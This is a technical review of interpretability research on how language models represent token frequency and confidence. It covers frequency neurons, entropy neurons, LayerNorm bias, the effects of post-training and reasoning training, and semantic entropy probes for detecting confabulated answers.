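$$-\sum_i f_i \log p_i \;=\; -\sum_i f_i \log f_i \;+\; \sum_i f_i \log \frac{f_i}{p_i}$$

The model cannot change the first term. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $p$ from $f$, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The best guess is therefore the unigram distribution. In *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) compare this to predicting the next word in a language one does not know.

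In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen trained four language models and found that early in training, the predictions of all four approached the unigram distribution, meaning how often each token occurs overall. The predictions later moved away from it as the models learned to use context.

Something similar may happen within a single run of a trained model. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) turned each layer's hidden states into next-token predictions with a tuned lens, a linear map trained to match the model's final output. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced almost 80% of these early guesses. The lens could produce some of this pattern, since a map trained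 this way does best by guessing common tokens when the hidden state contains little information. Gupta and colleagues ran control experiments on the lens and concluded that the pattern reflects what the early layers contain.

Stolfo and colleagues looked for the same fallback in the final output of Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. Across 10,000 tokens, the KL divergence from the unigram distribution tended to be smaller when the output entropy was higher. Part of this correlation follows from the definition of KL divergence, which is large whenever the model gives tokens much less probability than their frequency. A model that puts 99% of its probability on one token does this to nearly all the others, so flattening its distribution in almost any way would at first reduce the divergence. Ablating neurons gives better evidence that frequency plays a special role.

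### The frequency direction

Stolfo and colleagues define the frequency direction as the list of log frequencies with their mean subtracted:

$$v_i = \log f_i - \frac{1}{V}\sum_j \log f_j$$

It has one entry for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, so it is a direction in the space of logits and not in the residual stream. Adding $\alpha v$ to the logits multiplies each $e^{z_i}$ by $f_i^{\alpha}$ and by a constant that the softmax cancels:

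$$p'_i = \frac{p_i\, f_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j\, f_j^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose a rare token has a probability of 0.8 and a common one 0.2, and the common token is 100 times as frequent. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the common token gains a factor of $100^{0.25}$, or about 3.16, relative to the rare one, so the rare token falls to about 0.56 and the common one rises to about 0.44. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the factor is 10 and the common token becomes more likely, at about 0.71 to 0.29, a reversal that changing the temperature cannot produce.

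A negative $\alpha$ favours rare tokens, and its effect on confidence depends on which token was ahead. With $\alpha = -0.25$, the rare token's lead of 0.8 to 0.2 grows to 0.93 to 0.07. If the common token had been ahead by 0.8 to 0.2, the same change would have cut its lead to 0.56 to 0.44.

To find neurons that work through this direction, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each last-layer neuron and recomputed the logits. They then repeated the ablation, but restored the component of the logits along $v$ to its original value:

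$$\tilde z^{-i} = z^{-i} + \frac{z\cdot v - z^{-i}\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

Here $z$ are the original logits and $z^{-i}$ are the logits after ablating neuron $i$. If restoring this component greatly reduces the ablation's effect on the loss, most of the neuron's effect came from shifting the logits along the frequency direction.

In Pythia 410M, some neurons acted substantially through the frequency direction, and ablating them changed the divergence from the unigram distribution about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did. In Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, the frequency direction accounted for about 60% of the effect of the strongest such neurons. Entropy neurons changed the divergence much more in GPT-2 Small, so token frequency neurons may matter less there. Other neurons had a larger effect when the component along $v$ was restored, so their influence through the frequency direction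 normally offsets part of their other effects.

The test does not isolate a neuron's direct contribution to the logits, because it lets the final normalisation adjust. A neuron that only rescales the logits therefore also changes their component along $v$. Like LogitVar, the product $z \cdot v$ counts every token in the vocabulary equally, so it can miss changes among the few plausible tokens.

### A neuron that suppresses common words

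Stolfo and colleagues closely examined neuron 23.417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M. When its activation rises, the output moves closer to the unigram distribution and the model becomes less confident. Although the neuron moves the output towards the unigram distribution, its output vector has a negative projection onto the frequency direction, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones.

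This can happen when a common token already has more probability than its frequency warrants. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. Applying $\alpha = -0.5$ divides the common token's relative weight by 3, which changes the probabilities to about 0.94 and 0.06. The model is now less confident and closer to the unigram distribution, although the change favoured the rare token. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model is biased on average towards predicting common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

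The sign of one neuron's effect is weak evidence for such a general bias. The analysis covered tokens that the model predicted correctly, which are probably common words more often than average. Even in a model whose probabilities matched the true frequencies over a whole corpus, the neuron could have this effect if it were active mainly where a common word is nearly certain, such as "of" after "in spite".

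Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) report in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* that a larger model, Pythia 12B, over-predicts frequent words. They counted how often each token was the model's top prediction and found that this count rose more steeply than the token's frequency in the corpus. But a well-calibrated model could show the same pattern. If "the" had a probability of 0.4 in some set of contexts and every other token had less, it would be the top prediction every time but correct only 40% of the time.

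Training could nonetheless create a real bias. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Pinto and colleagues that weight decay penalises rare tokens disproportionately. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) identifies another cause in Adam and similar training algorithms, which divide each update by a running estimate of recent gradient sizes. When a rare token appears, its large gradient raises the estimate, which shrinks the update that would raise the token's probability. The estimate then decays until the token next appears, so the many small downward updates in between are shrunk less. For a simplified case in which the token appears at regular intervals, Kar proves that training settles at a probability below the token's true frequency.

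Under Kar's formula, with a typical setting and batches of 4,096 tokens, a token that makes up 0.0012% of the text gets about 77% of its proper probability, and one ten times rarer gets only 3%. Large training runs use much bigger batches, which weakens the effect. With two million tokens per batch, the formula gives the same 77% for a token that appears about once in 40 million. Kar tested the theory on a toy model and a small language model trained on artificial data, so the effect's importance for Pythia is unknown.

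In repeated text, neuron 23.417 has the opposite effect and makes the model more confident. Stolfo and colleagues fed Pythia 410M sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. The neuron's activation rose during the copy, and removing the increase raised the output entropy. The algebra of the frequency direction suggests that this happens because the model can often predict a rare token with high probability in a copied passage, and suppressing common tokens then widens that token's lead. A neuron with one fixed output vector can therefore raise or lower confidence, depending on what the rest of the network has already predicted.

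### The fixed bias in LayerNorm

In models with LayerNorm, the learned shift $\beta$ in the final normalisation also biases the output towards common words. The logits are $z = c + b$, where $c$ depends on the context and $b = W_U\beta$ is the fixed score that the shift gives each token.

In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) showed that $b$ encodes word frequency in GPT-2. They averaged each model's predictions over 5,000 passages, with and without $b$, and measured the KL divergence between each average and the word frequencies of the training text. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss.

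| GPT-2 model | Divergence with the shift | Divergence without it | Perplexity with the shift | Perplexity without it | Rank correlation of $b$ with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 | 0.78 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 | 0.43 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 0.61 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 | 0.70 |

Without the shift, GPT-2 Small gives far too much probability to rare words. The shift makes little difference in the two largest models, so they must encode most of their information about frequency elsewhere, although $b$ still correlates with frequency in both. Meister and colleagues' translation models had an explicit bias for each output token, which is an obvious place to store this information, but it barely changed during training.

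The bias $b$ reflects word frequencies in the text a model is trained on. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small further on machine-learning abstracts, the rank correlation between $b$ and word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. The correlation of $b$ with word frequency in the original training text fell only from 0.78 to 0.73.

When an entropy neuron multiplies the divisor by $T$, only $c$ shrinks:

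$$z' = \frac{c}{T} + b, \qquad p'_i \propto \left(e^{c_i}\right)^{1/T} e^{b_i}$$

Suppose a rare token has a context logit of 6 and a bias of 0, while a common token has a context logit of 2 and a bias of 3. Their totals are 6 and 5, so the rare token is more likely, with a probability of 0.73. Dividing the context logits by $T = 2$ changes the totals to 3 and 4, so the common token now has the probability of 0.73. The common token becomes more likely once $T$ exceeds 4/3, which is the rare token's lead in context logits (4) divided by the common token's lead in bias (3).

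As $T$ grows, the output approaches the distribution that $b$ alone would give, which favours common words in GPT-2 Small. An entropy neuron can therefore pull the output towards common words without adding anything along the frequency direction. Word frequency then acts as a prior and context as the evidence. This may partly explain why entropy neurons changed the divergence from the unigram distribution so much in GPT-2 Small, where the bias has its strongest effect. Flattening alone would also reduce the divergence, and neither Stolfo and colleagues nor Kobayashi and colleagues measured the effects of flattening and the bias separately.

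### Frequency in models with RMSNorm

Many newer models, including the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models that Xu tested, lack this route because their final RMSNorm adds no shift. In these models, a larger divisor moves the output towards equal probabilities for all tokens rather than towards common words.

Such models can still favour common words in other ways. Macocco and colleagues studied *outlier dimensions*, entries of the last layer's output vector that have extreme values on most inputs. Llama 3 8B has 12 of them among its 4,096 entries. They had the model predict the next token after each of 50,000 Wikipedia passages. Setting the 12 entries to zero lowered accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 8,034 to 12,030. When they instead set all the other entries to zero, the model predicted just 150 different tokens, most often "in", a comma, an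 opening bracket or "and".

They found a similar pattern in Pythia 12B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 13B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it was weak or absent in OPT 13B, Gemma 9B and StableLM 12B. Because the outlier dimensions are large on most inputs, they work much like a fixed bias. In a model with RMSNorm, though, the normalization divides them by the same number as every other dimension. If an entropy neuron increases that number, their contribution shrinks along with the contextual evidence and gains no relative weight.

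### Follow-up studies

Stolfo and colleagues tested for token frequency neurons in only three models, all of which used LayerNorm and had at most about a billion parameters. In the closest follow-up, *Emergent Specialization* (2025), Liu, Wang and Li used the same kind of ablation to find last-layer neurons that strongly affect the loss on rare words. These made up 1.7% of the neurons in Pythia 410M. In *Distributed Specialization* (2025), the same researchers found such a group, about 1% of the layer, in GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion. They found no such group when they ranked neurons by their effect on common tokens instead.

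This is only indirect support for token frequency neurons. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much of each effect was mediated by the frequency direction. A neuron that promotes a few chemical terms could affect the loss on rare words as much as one that promotes all rare tokens.

Extending the original test is difficult because it requires the token frequencies of the training text, which most developers do not publish. For GPT-2, Stolfo and colleagues estimated them from 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. OLMo 2 would suit a replication because its training data is public and it uses RMSNorm, which would rule out any contribution from a fixed LayerNorm bias.

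## What activates entropy neurons and what changes without them

Entropy neurons flatten or sharpen a model's predictions by different amounts on different tokens. If their activation depended on how likely a prediction is to be wrong, they would be regulating confidence case by case. They might instead respond to something simpler that is only correlated with errors. The most detailed evidence comes from neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small (neuron 2378 in layer 11, the last of twelve layers counting from zero).

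### Hedging against confident errors

Stolfo and colleagues tested this neuron by clipping its activation, which means they set it back to its average whenever it rose higher. They then compared the loss on each token with and without clipping.

With the neuron working normally, the loss was slightly higher on tokens that GPT-2 Small predicted correctly, and much lower on tokens where it had confidently predicted something else. In one passage of web text, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes", but the text continued differently. The neuron was active and kept the loss from spiking. Clipping neuron 31.3228, the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, also lowered entropy, reduced the loss on correct predictions, and increased it on incorrect ones.

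Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging. It can reduce the average loss because the loss on a wrong prediction has no upper limit, while the loss on a right one cannot fall below zero. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with logits of 10 and 0. The loss is almost zero if the first token comes next and 10 if the second does. Halving the logits raises the first loss to about 0.007 and lowers the second to about 5. This reduces the average loss if the model is wrong more than about once in 750 such predictions.

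This pattern does not by itself show that the neuron tracks errors. Anything that flattens a distribution raises the loss on confident correct predictions and lowers it on confident errors, so a neuron that was active at random would produce the same pattern. A better test would compare predictions that have the same confidence without the neuron and check whether the neuron is more active on the wrong ones. Stolfo and colleagues did not report this comparison, but they did find that text that repeats itself reliably activates the neuron.

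### Repeated text

If "Mr Smith" has appeared once in a story, "Smith" is a good guess the next time "Mr" appears. Transformers make such predictions with induction heads, a type of attention head that Nelson Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. Typically, a head in an earlier layer first records at each position which token came before it. At the second "Mr", the induction head uses this record to attend to the "Smith" that followed the first "Mr", and raises the logit of "Smith".

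Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same kind of duplicated 100-token passages they gave Pythia 410M. The model can predict most of the second half by copying from the first, and its loss and entropy fell in the second half. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially. In both GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B, entropy neurons were among the last-layer neurons that changed most.

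Neuron 11.2378 became more active during the copy. Clipping it to its average activation from the first half of the input lowered output entropy by up to 70%. This percentage is large partly because entropy was already low. Clipping neurons 11.584 and 11.2123 slightly raised entropy, so copying also activates neurons that make the model more confident.

Exact copies of 100 tokens are unusual in ordinary text, so Stolfo and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 web passages in which the same sequence of six tokens occurred twice. Clipping neuron 11.2378 still lowered entropy, but by at most 20%.

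Another experiment tested whether induction heads cause the neuron's activation to rise. It disabled selected heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token of the text, as many heads do anyway when inactive. Disabling one induction head in layer 5 lowered the neuron's mean activation from about 9 to about 4. Disabling either of two other induction heads made little difference, but disabling all three brought the activation close to its level in the first half. Disabling non-copying heads in the same layers had little effect.

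### Copying or unreliability?

The output of an induction head depends partly on which token it is copying. To remove this dependence, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the layer 5 head's output with its average over the second half of the sequences. The activation of neuron 11.2378 fell only from about 9 to about 8. Most of the head's influence on the neuron therefore comes from a general signal that copying is under way, whichever token is being copied.

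This signal alone is not enough to activate the neuron. Adding the same average output in the first half, where nothing has repeated yet, hardly raised the activation. Stolfo and colleagues speculate that later components combine it with a signal from heads that detect duplicate tokens. The connection also seems to be indirect. The induction heads' own output often lowers the activation of neurons that become more active during copying, and components in layers 8 to 11 appear to turn this decrease into an increase.

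These results suggest that neuron 11.2378 responds to copying rather than to unreliability itself. Its activation increases over the course of an exact copy, even though the next token becomes easier to predict as the match grows longer.

Copying could still be a useful sign of *over*confidence. In ordinary text, a repeated phrase sometimes ends differently the second time. If induction heads raise the copied token's logit more than this risk warrants, flattening the distribution during copying improves predictions on average. The neuron would correct a general bias without estimating how likely the current copy is to fail.

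Neuron 11.2870 comes closer to such an estimate. It is strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repeat, where it raises entropy. More uncertainty is reasonable there because a second "Mr" may well introduce someone other than Smith, whereas after 20 matching tokens the passage is very probably a copy. The induction head in layer 5 produces this pattern by raising the neuron's activation at first and lowering it later in the repeat.

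One could test the two explanations with copies that contain occasional changes. If one token in ten differed from the original, induction heads would still have plenty to copy, but their predictions would be wrong more often. A neuron that tracks reliability should then be more active than in an exact copy.

Models that answer questions from supplied documents offer a more natural test, because they sometimes copy from the documents and sometimes make things up. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, studied six open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, nearly all of them explicitly chat versions. To find induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of $L$ tokens twice and scored each head by

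$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} a_{L+j,\,j+1}$$

An attention head's score is its average attention from each token in the second copy of a sequence to the token that followed the same token in the first. An inactive head puts most of its attention on a single uninformative token, such as a punctuation mark. The five highest-scoring heads were more inactive while the model wrote answers that the documents did not support, and their inactivity distinguished these answers from supported ones with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.73.

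Ablating induction heads on correct answers with strong copying raised the loss and the entropy, and tended to reduce the activation of entropy neurons in all three models tested this way. Ablating 30 entropy neurons then lowered entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons in the same layer barely changed it. Induction heads therefore make the model more confident overall, but they also activate entropy neurons that undo part of that increase in confidence.

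This is further evidence that these neurons do not detect errors, since they tend to be more active during copying, which is associated with correct answers. The evidence is indirect because Kuleshova and colleagues did not compare the neurons' activation on correct and incorrect answers. They also selected the neurons by low LogitVar alone and did not test whether the neurons act through the normalisation.

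Kuleshova and colleagues argue that entropy can therefore be misleadingly high when a model correctly copies its answer. Their correction multiplies the entropy by the inactivity of the induction heads, so that entropy counts for less during copying. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the correction raised the AUROC for Qwen3 8B only from 0.79 with average entropy alone to 0.80. Many CoQA answers are a plain yes or no, which leaves little to copy. The correction helped more on longer answers, where its AUROC was up to 7.8% higher than the next best method's.

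### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

If entropy neurons suppress copying, models should copy more without them. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with prompts that state a falsehood and then repeat its opening words, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can continue with "Italy", which matches the context, "France", which matches the knowledge it stored in training, or an answer that matches neither. For each fact, they chose the three false answers to which the model assigned the lowest probability, to make sure it had not learned them.

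They then ablated the selected entropy neurons and recorded how often the source of the answer changed. As a control, they ablated 100 random sets of other last-layer neurons, each the same size as the set of entropy neurons. The table gives the results, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

| Model | Answers that changed source | Percentile among random sets | Share of "neither" answers that switched to context | Share of knowledge-based answers that switched to context |
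|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 98 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 91 | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 99 | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

At most 1% of answers changed source in any model. In Phi-1.5, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3 8B, the entropy neurons changed more answers than nearly all the random sets did. The difference is less convincing in Pythia 1.4B and Mistral 7B, where 7 to 9% of the random sets had at least as large an effect.

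Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. In four of the five models, ablating these neurons made answers that matched neither source more likely to switch to the context. But such answers can be rare. Judging from the figures for Phi-1.5, roughly one answer in six matched neither source, and 2.5% of those switched, or about 4 prompts in 1,000.

There is much less evidence that the neurons keep the prompt from overriding stored knowledge. Only Phi-1.5 and Mistral 7B switched from knowledge-based to context-based answers more often than in the control. In Llama 3 8B, some answers switched to stored knowledge: 3.1% of the "neither" answers (0.1% in the control) and 0.4% of the context-based answers (0.0% in the control).

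The choice of average may partly explain why the effects are so small. Tighidet and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the same set of prompts, all of which contain repetition. If repetition raises a neuron's activation, the average includes most of that increase, so the ablation removes only the differences between prompts and leaves the general response to copying in place.

### Why greedy answers changed at all

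These results are puzzling if entropy neurons only rescale the logits. The models decoded greedily, always picking the token with the highest logit. Uniform rescaling doesn't change which token that is, so ablation would not have changed any answers.

In GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-1.5, "neither" answers switched to the context more often than knowledge-based answers did. One possible explanation is the fixed bias in the final LayerNorm. If ablation makes the LayerNorm divisor smaller, the bias has less relative weight. In GPT-2 Small, where the bias favours common words, the model might then switch from a common word that matches neither the context nor stored knowledge to a specific name. The bias would not explain a preference for the context over stored knowledge, because both affect the part of the logits that depends on the prompt.

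Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B use RMSNorm, which adds no such bias, yet some of their answers also switched. Apart from rounding errors, these switches must come from the neurons' direct effect on the logits. The neurons' output vectors do not lie entirely in the null space, and a neuron with low LogitVar can still affect the logits of two plausible tokens.

Even a very small effect like this can change the model's answer when two answers are nearly tied. In one example, Phi-1.5 was given the prompt "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is", and ablation changed its answer from "English" to "Japanese". If the logits had been 5.02 for "English" and 5.00 for "Japanese", raising the second by 0.03 would have been enough. Near-ties are probably uncommon, which would fit the low rates in the table.

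The direct effect is much clearer in a stronger intervention, where Tighidet and colleagues set the neurons to three standard deviations above their average activation, or to the highest observed value if that was lower. In Llama 3 8B, this changed the source of 99.5% of answers. Uniform rescaling could not do this in a model without a fixed bias, however large the divisor.

The experiment therefore shows that these neurons can influence which answer a model gives, but not that they do so by regulating its confidence. The frozen-divisor test would show whether they do.

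Rescaling would affect the answers if the software drew tokens at random from the distribution. Suppose the context answer has a probability of 0.8 and the stored answer 0.2. Halving the logits changes these to 0.67 and 0.33. This flattening raises the probability of the less likely answer, whether that answer comes from the prompt or from stored knowledge, so it does not consistently favour stored knowledge.

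### Changes in confidence after post-training

Chat models become overconfident during post-training, which usually consists of supervised fine-tuning on example answers and often includes reinforcement learning. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* whether changes in entropy neurons could cause this overconfidence.

Du and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. In each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors and selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar. In all five comparisons, 8 to 10 of the ten neurons were the same in both versions. For these shared neurons, they calculated the ratio of the output vector's length to the logarithm of its LogitVar, ignoring the sign. The ratio averaged about 0.088, and the average difference between versions was at most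 0.0017. They conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the change in confidence.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the comparison covers only the weights. An entropy neuron's effect also depends on its activation, which depends on its input weights and on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. The effect depends on the length of the rest of the stream too, since the same added vector changes the divisor less when the stream is long. Post-training could change any of these while leaving the output vectors almost the same.

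Similar weights are weak evidence of similar activity. *H-Neurons* (2025) examined a different group of neurons, whose activity is associated with hallucinations, and found that their weights changed very little between the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model. But activation sizes often shift considerably during fine-tuning, so the study could not use the same detection threshold for both versions.

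Another limitation is that Du and colleagues considered only the quarter of neurons with the longest output vectors. They may have missed the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that best fit the definition, since the best-fitting neurons in the closely related Llama 3 8B have short output vectors.

The ablations by Kuleshova and colleagues suggest that entropy neurons still affect confidence in chat models, but did not include the corresponding base models. To compare the two directly, researchers could give both versions the same prompts, record the neurons' activations, and measure how much the difference in entropy shrinks when the activations in one version are set to those in the other.

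Part of the overconfidence probably has other causes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. A fixed change in the output weights would not by itself produce this difference, because the model must also distinguish its own answers from the user's. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence, such as "I am 95% sure", to a small set of components in the middle and late layers. Within each model, the components found on different datasets overlapped by at least 80%. Stated confidence and token probabilities can differ, so these components may not be the ones that lower output entropy.

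### Models trained to reason

No published work appears to test entropy neurons in models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Such a test would be useful because this training changes entropy a great deal. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that output entropy falls when models are rewarded for answers that can be checked automatically, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and that it falls faster on prompts from the training domain than on others. Weaker entropy neurons could contribute to this drop, but a uniform weakening alone would not explain the difference between domains.

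Some of the changes also begin too early in the network for last-layer neurons to cause them. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) estimated the entropy of the predictions at each layer. In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10. In a version trained with reinforcement learning, it stayed above 5 nats until between layers 15 and 20. These figures depend on the method used to turn intermediate hidden states into predictions, but a neuron in the last layer cannot affect earlier layers at the same token.

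The effect of training also varies over the course of an answer. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared how token-level confidence changes in correct and incorrect reasoning chains. After supervised fine-tuning, confidence was higher in correct chains for most of the reasoning and rose more sharply near the final answer. After reinforcement learning, early confidence only weakly predicted correctness, but confidence over the whole chain clearly distinguished correct chains from incorrect ones. If entropy neurons contribute to these patterns, their activation would have to vary with the stage of reasoning.

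*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports the closest experiment on the last layer of a reasoning model. It used a sparse autoencoder to find confidence-related vectors in a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Adding one of these vectors during a run greatly reduced how often the model reflected on its work or went back to try another approach. Because the change was in the last layer, it could affect later reasoning only through the tokens the model produced. The vectors could work like entropy neurons and sharpen the whole distribution, or just lower the logits of words such as "wait" that begin a reconsideration. Freezing the divisor in the final normalisation step while adding the vectors would help distinguish these explanations.

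## Probes that read semantic uncertainty from hidden states

Output entropy, which last-layer neurons adjust, describes uncertainty about a single next token. Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over the meanings of whole answers. Researchers calculate it by having a model answer the same question many times, but a simple classifier can estimate it from the hidden states of a single run, even before the model has written anything. There is much less evidence that the model itself uses this information.

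### From sampled answers to semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a method for detecting made-up answers in 2024. The model first answers a question several times, usually ten, with each answer sampled at random from its token probabilities. A second language model then groups the answers by meaning. It puts two answers in the same group only if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. If the question is where the Eiffel Tower is, "It's in Paris" and "It's in France" count as different answers, because the first entails the second but the second doesn't entail the first.

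The last step is to compute the entropy over the groups. With $c_j$ answers in group $j$ and $N$ answers in total,

$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_j \frac{c_j}{N} \log \frac{c_j}{N}$$

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning. The three $-p \ln p$ terms are about 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats. It would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning, even if their wording differed, and would reach its maximum of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats, if every answer had a different meaning.

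This method takes a lot of computation because it needs ten answers and many comparisons between them. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reduces the computation by also using the probability of each sampled answer. With a single sample, the formula above always gives zero. But if the model gave that answer a probability of 0.9, all other meanings share at most 0.1, so semantic entropy is likely to be low. If the probability was 0.05, semantic entropy may be high. The paper's method needed 59% as many samples to detect errors equally well.

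### Training a probe on semantic entropy

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, asked whether a probe could replace the sampling altogether. For each training question, they had the model write its most likely answer and saved the hidden states. They then sampled ten more answers and computed the semantic entropy. The probe learned to predict whether this was high or low:

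$$P(\text{high entropy}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, and $w$ and $b$ are the values the probe learns. Kossen and colleagues separated high scores from low ones using the threshold that made the scores within each group most similar, measured by squared distance from the group's average. The labels come entirely from the model's own answers, so training does not require knowing which answers are correct.

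They trained probes at every layer and at two token positions: the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, and the last token of the answer. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ Open and BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. For short answers, they used Llama 2 7B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini (3.8B). For full-sentence answers, they used Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. All the models date from 2023 or 2024.

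Probes at the end of short answers predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Accuracy generally rose towards the later layers for short answers, but more often peaked at intermediate layers for full sentences. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mainly encode the next token, which in a sentence often has more to do with grammar than with the answer.

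Probes at the end of the prompt did only slightly worse, so before the model starts to answer, its hidden state already contains information about how much repeated answers would vary. The model could use a signal at this position to influence the whole answer, whereas a signal at the end of the answer comes too late to affect it.

Probes on Llama 2 7B's hidden states had very high AUROC on BioASQ, even in the early layers. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy because their answers can have few different meanings. A probe could therefore score well just by recognising the question format.

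To test whether the probe tracks uncertainty or only something correlated with it, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer along with each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy also fell, even though its training data included no prompts with passages. This supports the view that the probe tracks uncertainty, but a long passage also changes the hidden state in other ways. An irrelevant passage of the same length would have been a useful control.

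### Transfer to new tasks

A probe for semantic entropy can also detect errors, on the assumption that varied answers are more often wrong. Kossen and colleagues compared it with accuracy probes, which learn directly from labels of correct and incorrect answers. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, accuracy probes detected errors better for Llama 2 7B on every dataset except NQ Open. Averaged over datasets, the two kinds of probe performed similarly across models, with differences ranging from 2.8 AUROC points in favour of the semantic entropy probes to 2.0 points against them.

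The semantic entropy probes had a clearer advantage on datasets they had not seen in training. Their AUROC was higher by 10.5 points for Mistral 7B, 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini, 7.7 for Llama 2 7B and 6.2 for Llama 3 70B. They still did worse than sampling ten answers and computing semantic entropy directly.

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. Semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the model's hidden states may represent it more directly than they represent correctness, which also depends on the outside world. Accuracy probes may also learn shortcuts specific to a dataset, such as which topics the model knows well. Semantic entropy was easier to predict than correctness, but results on BioASQ, which includes yes-or-no questions, suggest that the type of question can be part of the reason.

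All four datasets consist of factual questions, so these tests cover a fairly narrow kind of transfer. Srey, Wu and colleagues (*From Signals to Transfer*, 2026) tested a wider range, with seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. They trained probes to predict correctness from 19 kinds of internal signal in five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

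Simple linear probes on raw hidden states or attention weights were hard to outperform when trained and tested on the same dataset, and they reached most of their performance with 128 to 256 labelled examples. Performance fell on other datasets, and especially on other question formats. More complex probes generally transferred worse. Performance fell less with compact signals, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens or a measure of how much the hidden states vary inside the model. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) similarly combined hidden states with token probabilities and entropy as inputs to a probe.

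Probe accuracy also depended on how the model answered. Asking Qwen3 8B or Gemma 3 12B to explain its multiple-choice answer in one sentence generally made the probes less accurate, although the answers were no less accurate. Longer reasoning partly restored the probes' accuracy. A direction that tracks uncertainty in direct answers may therefore track it poorly when the model explains its answer.

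Srey and colleagues varied the probes' input signals but always trained the probes to predict correctness, so their results don't show whether training on semantic entropy would help across question formats as it did across factual datasets. Other researchers have begun to extend the method beyond factual questions. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) adapts it to code by grouping programs by what they do, and *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to a model that searches the web before answering.

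### Consistent errors

Semantic entropy measures agreement among a model's answers, so even a probe that predicted it perfectly would assign low uncertainty to a wrong answer that the model always gives. Ciosek and colleagues therefore describe the method as a detector of confabulations, errors in which a model makes up arbitrary details that are likely to change between attempts.

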